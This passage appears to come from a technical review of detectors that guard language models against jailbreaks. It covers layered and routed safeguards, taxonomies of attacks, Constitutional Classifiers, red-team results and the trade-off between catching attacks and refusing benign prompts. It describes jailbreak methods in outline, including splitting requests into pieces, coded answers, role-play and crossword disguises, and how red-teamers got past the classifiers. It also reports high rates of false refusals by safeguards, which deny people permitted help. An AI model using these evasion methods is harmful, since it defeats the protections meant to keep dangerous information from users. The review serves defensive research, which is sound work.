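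The full system also did worse than tests of its parts had suggested. Without the guard model, the best single safeguard let 65% of attacks succeed. For 47% of requests, attacks got past all six safeguards when each was tested separately, so the estimate for the six together was 47%, but the measured figure was 57%. The search could look for a single prompt that worked against the whole system, so the results for separate prompts were a poor guide.

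#### False refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a benign prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna declined it. This measure is broader than a false alarm rate, since Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 benign test prompts even without safeguards.

With one safeguard in use at a time, false refusal rates ranged from 8% to 39%. Across the seven separate tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once. If the refusals had been independent, that share would have been 81%, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. Much of this overlap arises because all seven rates include the model's own refusals. Counting the model's own 8% only once lowers the share expected under independence to about 68%.

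When all seven ran together, though, false refusals reached 83%. The system refused every prompt that any safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none had. The any-alarm calculation doesn't account for those 23 because it assumes that each detector receives the same input as it would alone. Two of these safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which also affects the rest of the system.

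Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. The fluent attack's success rate fell only from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers set the middle-layer probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a set of general instructions, but the probe flagged 26% of the benign test prompts, which cover topics similar to those of the harmful ones. Anyone using the formula above therefore needs to measure *a* on the kind of input the system will receive.

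The study covers only two small, older models and attacks within a single message. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the full system refused every benign test prompt, so that test couldn't measure how false refusals combine. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, but the tests show that a defender can't infer a combination's performance from that of its parts.

### Sending each input to one specialist

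Routing avoids some of these problems. A first classifier, the router, identifies which type of attack an input resembles and sends the input to the specialist for that type. Each input then goes through one specialist instead of ten, which also saves computing time.

If the router sends a share *r*ᵢ of benign inputs to specialist *i*, and that specialist flags a share *a*ᵢ of the benign inputs it receives, the overall false alarm rate is the sum of *r*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ. If each input goes to one of ten specialists, and each specialist flags 0.5% of the benign inputs it receives, the overall rate is 0.5%. If every input went to all ten and their false alarms were independent, an any-alarm rule would give 4.9%. The real rate with routing is likely to be higher than an estimate based on benign prompts in general. For example, the role-play specialist receives the benign prompts with the most role-play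 in them, so it will flag a larger share of them.

Routing flags only inputs that an any-alarm rule over the same specialists would also flag, so it raises no more false alarms than that rule and catches no more attacks. If the router sends 90% of known attacks to the right specialist, which catches 95% of them, and the rest to a wrong one, which catches 10%, the system catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10%, or 86.5%, of known attacks.

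Maini and colleagues (2022) described an early design of this kind for image recognition in *Perturbation Type Categorization for Multiple Adversarial Perturbation Robustness*. It defends against images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A router identifies the type of alteration, then sends the image to a specialist classifier trained to resist that type. Maini and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because an alteration that misleads the router tends to be weaker against the specialist it reaches.

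#### A mixture of defenders

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied routing to jailbreaks. A language model first decides whether a prompt is benign, and benign prompts go straight to the protected model. If a prompt looks malicious, the router classifies it as either odd text added to a request or a harmful request in readable wording, such as a role-play story.

Each category has its own specialist, which rewrites the prompt in two ways. The specialist for odd text corrects the prompt's spelling and deletes random parts. The specialist for readable jailbreaks summarises the prompt and works out what the user wants. The protected model answers both rewritten versions, a filter removes harmful answers, and another model picks the better answer.

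The table shows how often attacks on Llama-2 succeeded with each rewriting method alone and with the whole system. Lower is better.

| Defence | Odd text added | Readable jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.3% |
| Correcting spelling | 3.6% | 26.0% |
| Deleting random parts | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Working out the user's intention | 39.3% | 0.5% |
| Summarising | 0% | 2.1% |
| Whole routed system | 0% | 1.0% |

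Spelling correction worked well against odd text but not at all against templates, which makes routing attractive. Summarising worked well against both, even though it is part of the specialist for readable jailbreaks. But it often led to answers that missed the point, in 39% of the odd-text tests and 76% of the template tests. The routed system reduced these rates to 11% and 5%.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from routing, because the whole system also filtered the model's answers and the separate methods didn't. Lu and colleagues credit that filter with reducing the off-topic answers. A good filter could also hide the router's mistakes. The main results don't include the router's accuracy or the share of benign prompts it treated as malicious, so they can't be used to compare its false alarm rate with those of other designs.

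#### When no route fits

An unseen attack may fit none of the router's categories, in which case the router in *AutoJailbreak* could fail in two ways. It could classify the prompt as benign and pass it to the protected model with no further defence, or classify it as malicious and then have to choose between two specialists that may both be wrong for it. For instance, neither specialist may suit a request written in a rare language or drawn in decorative characters, which is neither a readable story nor a normal request with odd text at the end. Lu and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests because not every model can read them.

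In the three-feature example, a router that compares the odd-character and role-play scores can send U1 to either specialist, and both catch it with cut-offs at 0.5. U2, the very long prompt, ties on the two scores, and neither specialist catches it. Changing the router would not help, because an any-alarm rule over the same two specialists also misses U2.

The defender can add a route for inputs that fit no category and put a general detector or a novelty detector at the end of it. If 10% of benign inputs take this route and the fallback detector flags 2% of them, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to the false alarm rate. But the router has to detect when an input fits no category, and classifiers often assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. To avoid relying on the router, the defender can instead run a general detector on every input and use the specialists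 only to name the attack.

### Separating malicious inputs first, then new ones

Many recent network systems apply this last idea in stages. The first stage separates benign from malicious inputs, and the next decides whether a malicious input is a known attack or a new one. *3D-IDS* (2023) justifies this order by noting that a classifier that has to choose directly among normal traffic and several known attacks may fail to label an unknown attack as anomalous. A first classifier that only has to recognise departures from normal behaviour can raise an alarm before the attack is identified.

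A first stage of this kind detects new attacks without identifying them as new. *A Hierarchical IDS for Zero-Day Attack Detection in Internet of Medical Things* (2025) describes this as a basic limitation of its own first stage, and adds one-class detectors to separate known attacks from unknown ones. More stages alone don't solve this problem. *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (Uddin, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels to label traffic as an attack, then by broad type, then by specific type. The second and third levels can only assign the labels of known attacks, so a new attack that raises an alarm will get the wrong name.

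#### Two different success rates

Suppose that stage one flags 80% of an unseen class, and stage two labels 60% of those as new. Of 1,000 such attacks:

| Result | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Alarm, labelled as new | 480 |
| Alarm, labelled as a known attack | 320 |
| No alarm | 200 |

The system detects 80% of the attacks but recognises only 48% of all attacks as new. Improving stage two can raise the 48% to 80% at most, because stage two never receives the 200 attacks that stage one missed. Blocking every flagged input stops 80% of the attacks, whatever their labels. An analyst who wants to study new attacks sees only 48% of them, and a response chosen by label could be wrong for the 32% labelled as known attacks.

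False alarms from stage one also reach stage two, which can label many of them new because most benign inputs don't resemble any known attack. Suppose the unseen class supplies 100 of a million inputs, stage one flags 1% of benign inputs, and stage two labels 60% of those new. The pool of "new attacks" will then contain 48 real ones and about 6,000 benign inputs. The base-rate problem is therefore worse for new attacks than for attacks in general, unless stage one has a very low false alarm rate.

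#### The graph-and-flow system

In *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry*, Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022) tested two autoencoder stages separately and together. The first is trained to reconstruct only benign traffic, so a high reconstruction error suggests an attack. The second is trained only on known attacks, so a high error suggests that the attack is new.

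The system uses basic facts about each connection, such as its length and size, along with features of the network graph, a map of which machines communicate with each other. The graph features include how many other machines each one contacts and how central it is in the network. In the tests with three training networks, the first stage's AUC was 0.79 with 84 connection features alone and 0.999 with six connection features plus the graph features, although the two tests used partly different networks.

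The researchers held out each of nine attack classes in turn. The table shows the share of attacks in each of five of those classes that the system recognised as new, and how often a report of a new attack was correct. It doesn't show how many attacks raised an alarm of any kind.

| Held-out class | Recognised by stage two alone | Recognised by both stages together | "New" reports that were correct |
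|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that steal data | 29% | 28% | 60% |
| Ransomware | 48% | 40% | 78% |
| Remote-access malware | 45% | 45% | 71% |
| Botnets | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| Scanning | 91% | 89% | 93% |
| *Average of all nine* | *65%* | *63%* | *83%* |

Stage one was so accurate in these tests that it changed most results very little, with ransomware the main exception. If stage two worked equally well in both tests, stage one must have passed on about 83% of the ransomware, since 83% × 48% is 40%. Almost all the wrong reports of new attacks came from known attacks rather than benign traffic.

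That last result may overstate performance on a real network. Some of the malware came from a laboratory that supplied no benign traffic, so stage one could have recognised the laboratory's network instead of the malware. The held-out classes weren't completely unseen either. Redino and colleagues chose the features by how well they separated a held-out attack type, and set the novelty threshold to make reports of new attacks as accurate as possible while still catching some.

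The researchers also compared this design with a single autoencoder on a smaller set of attacks. The single network had an average AUC of 0.69, two networks had 0.83, and two with graph features had 0.93. The best version recognised 93% of new attacks in this smaller set. The 63% average came after the researchers added many more kinds of malware. Each known attack makes more possible inputs look familiar to stage two, so a longer list of known attacks may make a new one harder to recognise.

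#### Three stages and 47 attacks

*A Novel Multi-Stage Approach for Hierarchical Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, D'Hooge and colleagues, 2023) uses the anomaly score twice. As Uddin and colleagues describe the system, an anomaly detector picks out suspicious traffic, and a second stage tries to match it to known attacks. To reduce false alarms, a third stage uses the original anomaly score again to decide whether the unmatched traffic is an attack or benign.

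With a balanced set of thresholds, the best models correctly classified 41 of 47 zero-day attacks, or 87%. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 94%. The abstract also reports a balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, of up to 96%. It doesn't give a false alarm rate to go with the 87%. The result is encouraging, but it can't be ranked against a general detector or a specialist ensemble.

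#### Results for separate stages

In *MI2DAS*, Lian and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) report strong results for each stage of a system for industrial devices. The first stage, trained only on normal traffic, caught essentially every attack and had an overall accuracy of 95.3%. If it missed no attacks, all its errors were false alarms, which made up 4.7% of the test records. The false alarm rate would be higher than that, because it counts only benign records. If half the test records were benign, it would be 9.4%.

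For the next stage, one method recognised 88.2% of unknown attacks as unknown, and another recognised 81.3% of known attacks as known. These best results come from different methods, so a defender can't expect both from one. A method that labels more attacks as unknown will usually identify more of the unknown attacks but also mislabel more of the known ones.

#### Known attacks first

*MTH-IDS* (2021), a system for vehicles, reverses the order by first looking for known attacks, then sending everything that seems normal to a second stage. That stage trains on all known attacks under one label, so in this report's terms it is a general detector, although the paper calls it anomaly-based. It caught most of the unknown attacks inside the vehicle's network but not fuzzy attacks, which inject random messages.

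This order lets the general detector catch new attacks that the first stage missed. It is also an any-alarm rule, so the false alarms of both stages add up. If the first stage flags 0.5% of benign inputs and the second flags 1% of the rest, the total is about 1.5%. A second stage that can clear alarms from the first reduces false alarms, but the system then misses any real attack that the second stage clears. If the first stage flags 5% of benign inputs and the second clears four fifths of them, the total falls to 1%.

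## What the categories describe: technique, harm or shared features

Anyone who builds a specialist ensemble, or tests a detector by holding out a class of attack, has to define the classes. For language models, the two main choices are to sort attacks by technique, the method that gets a request past the model's safeguards (such as role-play or a cipher), or by harm, what someone could do with the answer (such as commit fraud). A prompt from an unseen class under one taxonomy can belong to a familiar class under the other.

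### One request under two taxonomies

Suppose that a detector's training data contain role-play jailbreaks and requests for help with fraud, but no puzzles and nothing about stalking.

| Prompt | By technique | By harm |
|---|---|---|
| A role-play story that asks for a scam email | Known | Known |
| A crossword whose solution asks for a scam email | Unseen | Known |
| A role-play story that asks for help with stalking | Known | Unseen |
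| A crossword whose solution asks for help with stalking | Unseen | Unseen |

The first two prompts ask for the same email and differ only in phrasing. A detector that relies on role-play wording would miss the crossword, which has none, while one that relies on the subject of the request may catch it if it can solve it. With the third prompt, the detector that relies on wording may catch the request and the one that relies on subject would miss it.

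*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) treats harms and techniques as independent dimensions, because an attacker can use one technique to seek many harms and many techniques to seek one harm. Holding out a class from training can therefore mean removing a technique, a harm, or only one combination of the two. Removing one combination is the mildest test, because the detector still trains on the technique and the harm in other combinations.

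Some attacks fit only one of the schemes. A harm taxonomy may have no category for prompt injection, and a technique taxonomy has none for a plainly worded harmful request. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) complain that detectors often mistake toxic text for a jailbreak, and they designed theirs to tell the two apart. A defender using their detectors would also need a way to handle plainly worded harmful requests.

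A less common option is to sort attacks by the weakness they exploit in the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has three such categories, plus one for mixed attacks. In "mismatched generalization", the model understands a kind of text, such as a rare language, that its safety training didn't cover. "Competing objectives" covers attacks that set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Attacks in the third category exploit a lack of robustness, for instance with odd text that changes the model's response. Mismatched generalization would group a rare language with a new cipher, but the two share no vocabulary, so the grouping wouldn't help a detector that counts words. It might help a detector that uses the model's activations, if the same weakness produces similar activations in both cases.

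### Turning written rules into training data

The best-documented harm-based detectors come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. One version covers chemical weapons. Its harmful topics include acquiring, producing and delivering certain restricted chemicals, and its harmless ones include school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products.

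The researchers turn the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the topics in the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. Further programs translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
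5. The researchers add a pool of ordinary text and train the classifiers on everything.

The label depends on the harm and stays the same when the technique changes, so training favours features of the underlying request. The resulting detector partly fits both designs, because it is general with respect to technique but specialises in one harm, chemical weapons.

Including data made from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had a pool of ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues think these examples help the classifier separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Without the examples, innocent questions about chemistry would get higher scores, and the researchers would have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them.

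### Judging the answer as well as the prompt

The 2025 system has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. A new technique changes the prompt, but an attacker who wants the same information still needs an answer that contains it. The length of U2, the very long prompt in the three-feature example, does not affect a classifier that examines only the answer. An attack with an unfamiliar prompt can therefore still produce a familiar kind of answer.

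The answer classifier updates its score with every token and stops the model when the score passes a threshold. The classifier has to act early because a user can read whatever has already appeared. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the text shown before the block still contained harmful information.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes missing from the training data. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This is good evidence that a harm-based detector can handle new techniques when the harm is known. But the 95% includes the model's own refusals, so it doesn't measure the classifiers alone. The researchers also chose the thresholds that did best on their jailbreak dataset, within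 limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the test was somewhat easier than facing a new technique in practice.

In a related experiment, the answer classifiers did better on the held-out jailbreaks than on the familiar ones. The researchers offer two explanations. Techniques that were new to the prompt classifier may still have produced answers that were familiar to the answer classifier. Some of the held-out jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse and stranger, which probably made those answers easier to flag. The second explanation is less encouraging, because a better attack might leave the answer looking normal.

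An attacker can also disguise the answer, for example by asking for it in code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. They instructed it to raise an alarm whenever a user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message contains. This is a rule about technique within a harm-based system. It covers cases where the answer classifier couldn't recognise the harm, but it also flags people who invent a code for fun.

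### Red-teaming results and refusals

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 183 were active. Participants tried to get ten questions answered, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in an area. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

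None of the 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine described methods that got more than six answers at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no method got more than five. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions until they seemed innocent, or produced very long answers that scored points for their length. Both approaches exploited the grading more than any gap in the classifiers.

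However, this early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. The later chemical-weapons version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the one people attacked for thousands of hours.

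Although the average false-alarm rate was low, the rate was higher for material close to the forbidden topic. The later version flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. It also blocked 3.4% of real users' conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers flagged fewer exam questions at the same level of robustness, so some of the false alarms probably came from the classifier's limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry rather than from the rules.

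### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a longer harmless text and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so the answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. These disguises also make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined fragments with disguised answers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

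The new design replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. A code word that seems harmless in the answer is easier to interpret next to the instructions that introduced it.

The researchers then reduced the computation the system needs by having a small classifier check all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, which adds almost no computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for those exchanges is a roughly equal mix of its score and the larger classifier's. The probe worked better with the larger classifier than a second, smaller classifier did, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's.

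People tried to get each version to answer eight questions about dangerous weapons. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are methods that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
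| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Even the exchange classifier's lead over the older design could be due to chance. It had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and we would expect about four at the older system's rate. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with the older system's 13 in 695,000, which is better evidence of an improvement. The tests also differed in which model the classifiers protected, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

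The fall in computation is much clearer than the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the difference between 0.38% and 0.05% therefore can't come from the changes in the table.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in even half the detail. Participants also found no such method for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find an attack is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

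### Harms outside the rules

The chemical-weapons classifiers have an obvious gap, because their list of topics to allow includes hacking into computers, counterfeiting money and planning an assassination. Sharma and colleagues don't consider these topics harmless, but these topics fall outside the rules, and the training data label them as harmless so that the classifiers learn a precise boundary. Training Mo and colleagues' specialists to output "none" for anything outside their area carried the same risk. Such a detector learns to let new kinds of harm through, so the defender has to rely on other safeguards, including the model's own refusals.

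One of the training experiments suggests that precise rules and a general sense of harm can conflict. Classifiers built from a safety-trained model did worse than classifiers built from a model without safety training. The researchers suspect that the safety-trained model had already learned a broader idea of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous, and that this conflicted with the narrower rules. A broad idea of harm might still help detect harms that no rule covers.

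Written rules let a defender prepare for a harm before anyone attempts it, because a model can generate examples from the description alone, but this works only for harms that someone has already thought of.

### Content filters against known jailbreaks

Results for broader harm-based filters are more mixed on how much judging the answer helps. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, applied published jailbreaks to 417 harmful requests and ran several filters on both the prompts and the answers. The table shows how Llama Guard, which looks for categories of harm, performed when protecting Mistral.

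| Attack | Attacks that worked without a filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically written jailbreak (AutoDAN) | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% |
| Rewritten and nested in a scenario (ReNeLLM) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 7% |
| Hidden in a programming task (CodeChameleon) | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% |
| Split into innocent-looking parts (DrAttack) | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |

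CodeChameleon fits the argument for judging answers, since its programming task hid the request better than the model's answer did. DrAttack doesn't fit it, because the attack produced a harmful answer 67% of the time but Llama Guard flagged only 31% of all its answers, and so missed more than half of the harmful ones. The percentage of answers flagged also depends on the protected model, since a refusal contains nothing to flag. A low percentage therefore need not mean that the filter failed.

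Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tested can be detected by at least one filter. Getting that coverage means flagging a prompt whenever any filter flags it, which also brings in every filter's false alarms. They also conclude that the filters still need to better balance catching attacks with letting benign prompts through.

On Mistral, Prompt Guard flagged at least 97% of the prompts from all nine attacks, including DrAttack. This result calls for caution because Wang and colleagues found that an early version of the filter caught only 6% of DrAttack prompts. The two studies may have counted alarms differently, because Prompt Guard had one label for jailbreaks and another for injections. Counting either label as an alarm would catch more attacks but also flag more benign prompts. All nine attacks were already published, so the results on them show how well filters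 detect known techniques, not new ones.

### Technique taxonomies

*Guarding the Guardrails* argues that harm categories are of little use against attacks spread over several turns, because the harm may become clear only at the end. Its taxonomy sorts jailbreaks by how they work, in seven families:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- claims of special privileges, such as an administrator mode
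- persuasion, for example through flattery or false urgency
- overload, which buries the request among other tasks
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals, such as an order never to refuse
- "data poisoning", which here means filling the conversation with false or harmful examples

To test and refine these families, the researchers had 48 students attack an Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 were successful attacks. Most conversations got more than one technique label, and role-play appeared 331 times in combination with other techniques. A new mixture of known techniques therefore needs no new category in this scheme, although it may still be new to a detector.

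MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops AI benchmarks, instead allows only one label per attack. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for a taxonomy that different organisations can apply in the same way. Categories must describe how a prompt manipulates the model, not the harm the attacker seeks, and each prompt must belong to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or "leaves". The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves. If an attack uses several techniques, its main one determines the leaf.

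Single labels make it easier to define a class hold-out, because two testers who remove the same leaf should remove the same prompts. With multiple labels, a tester who removes role-play has to decide whether to also remove every cipher prompt that contains some role-play. But even with single labels, a prompt in the cipher leaf may include role-play, so a detector could train on examples of the technique that was meant to be held out. A strict test would use both kinds of label and remove every prompt that contains any use of the held-out technique.

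#### The October 2026 benchmark

MLCommons first used this taxonomy in a full benchmark in October 2026. The organisers applied 12 attacks to 264 harmful requests in 11 categories of harm, and excluded one attack from the results because their automated judge couldn't handle it. The benchmark tests models, not detectors, but it allows a comparison of the two ways of sorting attacks. Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack.

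In this test, the jailbreak technique affected how often models gave unsafe answers more than the category of harm did. The average share of unsafe answers ranged from 12% for the least successful attack category to nearly 36% for role-play and templates, but only from about 15% to 23% across the harm categories. Without a jailbreak, the harm categories had ranged more widely, from 1.6% to 20.3%. For example, the models rarely gave unsafe answers to plain requests about violent crime, but under attack they did so about as often as for most other harms.

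When Maple and colleagues compared the automated judge with human labels, it had marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then mark about 37.9% of even a perfect model's answers as unsafe. The human-labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most. The judge's error rates on the full benchmark are therefore unknown, and small differences between categories mean little.

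The organisers keep the exact attacks secret, but all of them come from published research, practitioners' reports or public submissions, so the benchmark doesn't test unseen techniques. A developer may well have trained on the same technique without knowing which version the benchmark uses. The organisers also warn that a model can score well by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. This is one possible reason why three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

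### Category labels as a training signal

A defender can use categories without building separate specialists, for example by giving a single network several outputs. In Raudra, the most elaborate detector in *JavelinGuard*, a shared language model processes the prompt and feeds one output for jailbreaks and another for prompt injections. Each output weights the prompt's words in its own way. During training, errors on either label change the shared model, so it has to learn features that serve both labels, while the outputs can still specialise.

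The two outputs are independent, so a prompt can score high on both or low on both. An unseen attack can get past Raudra if it resembles neither known type. Datta and Rajasekar found that Raudra was the most robust of their five designs overall. But most of their test datasets don't distinguish jailbreaks from injections, so they merged the two labels for testing. The results therefore can't show how well each output detects its own type of attack.

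Category labels can also shape how a detector represents its inputs. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, train a network to place similar apps close together, using labels for malware families, which are groups of malicious programs with shared code or behaviour. For two apps at a distance *d*, the training penalty depends on what they are:

| Pair of apps | Penalty |
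|---|---|
| Malware from the same family | *d* |
| Malware from different families, or two benign apps | max(0, *d* − *m*) |
| One malicious app and one benign app | max(0, 2*m* − *d*) |

Here *m* is a fixed distance. If *m* is 1, two malicious apps from different families incur no penalty at a distance of 0.8, but two from the same family incur a penalty of 0.8. A malicious app and a benign one incur a penalty of 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 and none at 2 or more. The network therefore learns tight clusters for the families inside a looser region for all malware. A general detector trained only on "attack" and "benign" labels is not rewarded for learning these clusters, and a set of specialists is not rewarded for keeping them near one another. A new family may land in the wider malware region even if it is outside every cluster.

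Chen, Ding and Wagner tested the method on several years of later apps, with people labelling a small selection each month for retraining. It missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method, and its false alarm rate was 0.48%, compared with 0.86%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the family labels, because the method also changed how the researchers chose which apps to label. The averages also mix new families with new versions of old ones, so they don't give a detection rate for unseen families.

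### Categories in the instructions

A defender can also put the categories in a language model's instructions and ask it to apply them to each input. The defender can then change the rules by rewriting the instructions, without any training. This is a more specific version of asking a general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful.

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written rules, either alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, which started from a smaller model, blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, refused less of the ordinary traffic and cost less to run. Adding examples generally improved the prompted model but made each prompt longer. The comparison used one set of rules that had already gone into the trained classifiers' data, so it doesn't test the main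 attraction of written instructions, that a defender can add a rule for a new harm and use it at once.

*Guarding the Guardrails* reports a similar experiment with techniques instead of harms. The researchers gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked it to name the technique or answer "benign". They ran the test once without their taxonomy and once with it.

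| Result for GPT-5 | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. But all 91 conversations were attacks, and the researchers didn't measure false alarms, so the long description of jailbreak techniques could simply have made the model more suspicious of everything.

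GPT-5 was also poor at identifying techniques. In a second test, which included the model's earlier replies, GPT-5 found on average 22% of the correct technique families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques, the share rose from 14% to 20%. The taxonomy may therefore have helped GPT-5 notice that something was wrong, but it gave little help in identifying the technique.

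The experiment didn't test unseen techniques either, because the researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same conversations. To test them, the researchers could delete one family from the instructions at a time, measure how many attacks from that family GPT-5 still caught, and run the same instructions on benign conversations. If detection of the missing family rose as much as detection of the others, the benefit would come from general suspicion or a broader idea of what a jailbreak is. If it didn't rise at all, the instructions would be working more like a list of signatures.

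## After the first sighting: adding a specialist or retraining

Once somebody notices a new class of attack, the defender can collect examples, label them, train a detector on them, check it for new false alarms and deploy it. Attacks of that class keep getting through until the defender deploys the detector, so a design that misses more new attacks at first may still be the better choice if the defender can update it quickly.

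The two designs differ mainly in training and testing. A defender with a specialist ensemble can train one new detector and leave the others alone, while a defender with a general detector has to add the new examples to the old ones and retrain the whole classifier. The times below are invented, but the specialist's 150-fold advantage in training speed comes from an early experiment on network traffic.

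| Step | Full retraining | New specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 30 days | 30 days |
| Collect and label examples | 3 days | 3 days |
| Train | 14 days | 0.1 days |
| Test for false alarms | 2 days | 2 days |
| Deploy | 1 day | 1 day |
| *Total* | *50 days* | *36.1 days* |

The specialist saves almost all of the training time but shortens the whole process by only 28%. Noticing the attack after two days instead of 30 would save more, since the whole process would then take 22 days even with full retraining. Long delays are realistic. Stolfo, Lee and colleagues (2001) write in *Data Mining-based Intrusion Detectors* that new attacks go undetected for long periods before a person discovers them. They also suggest speeding up labelling by running a newly discovered attack in an isolated laboratory and recording the traffic it produces.

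It is easy to underestimate how much testing a new or retrained detector needs. Suppose a new specialist may flag at most 0.05% of benign inputs. If it flags none of 1,000 test inputs, the defender has learned little, because a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.2% would also flag none 14% of the time. The defender needs about 6,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%. After retraining a general detector, the defender also has to retest it on every known attack, because any of its scores may have changed.

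### Attaching a small classifier to the old model

The factor of 150 comes from an experiment in Fan and Stolfo's *Ensemble-based Adaptive Intrusion Detection* (2002). They wanted to avoid retraining on all the old and new data whenever a new attack appeared. In *Real Time Data Mining-based Intrusion Detection*, Lee, Stolfo and colleagues put such retraining at weeks or even months.

Their method starts from a model that labels each connection as normal, a known attack or an anomaly, like the one Fan, Miller and colleagues trained with artificial anomalies. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender trains a small classifier only on examples of that attack and normal traffic. If the old model labels a connection as an anomaly, the system passes it to the new classifier, and a set of decision rules combines the two outputs. The old model does not change, and the new classifier can use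 any learning method.

In tests on the DARPA data, this combination was about as accurate as a single model trained on everything, and the defender could produce it about 150 times faster, so two weeks of training would become a little over two hours. But similar overall accuracy doesn't guarantee similar detection of the new attack, because a new attack may account for very few of the connections.

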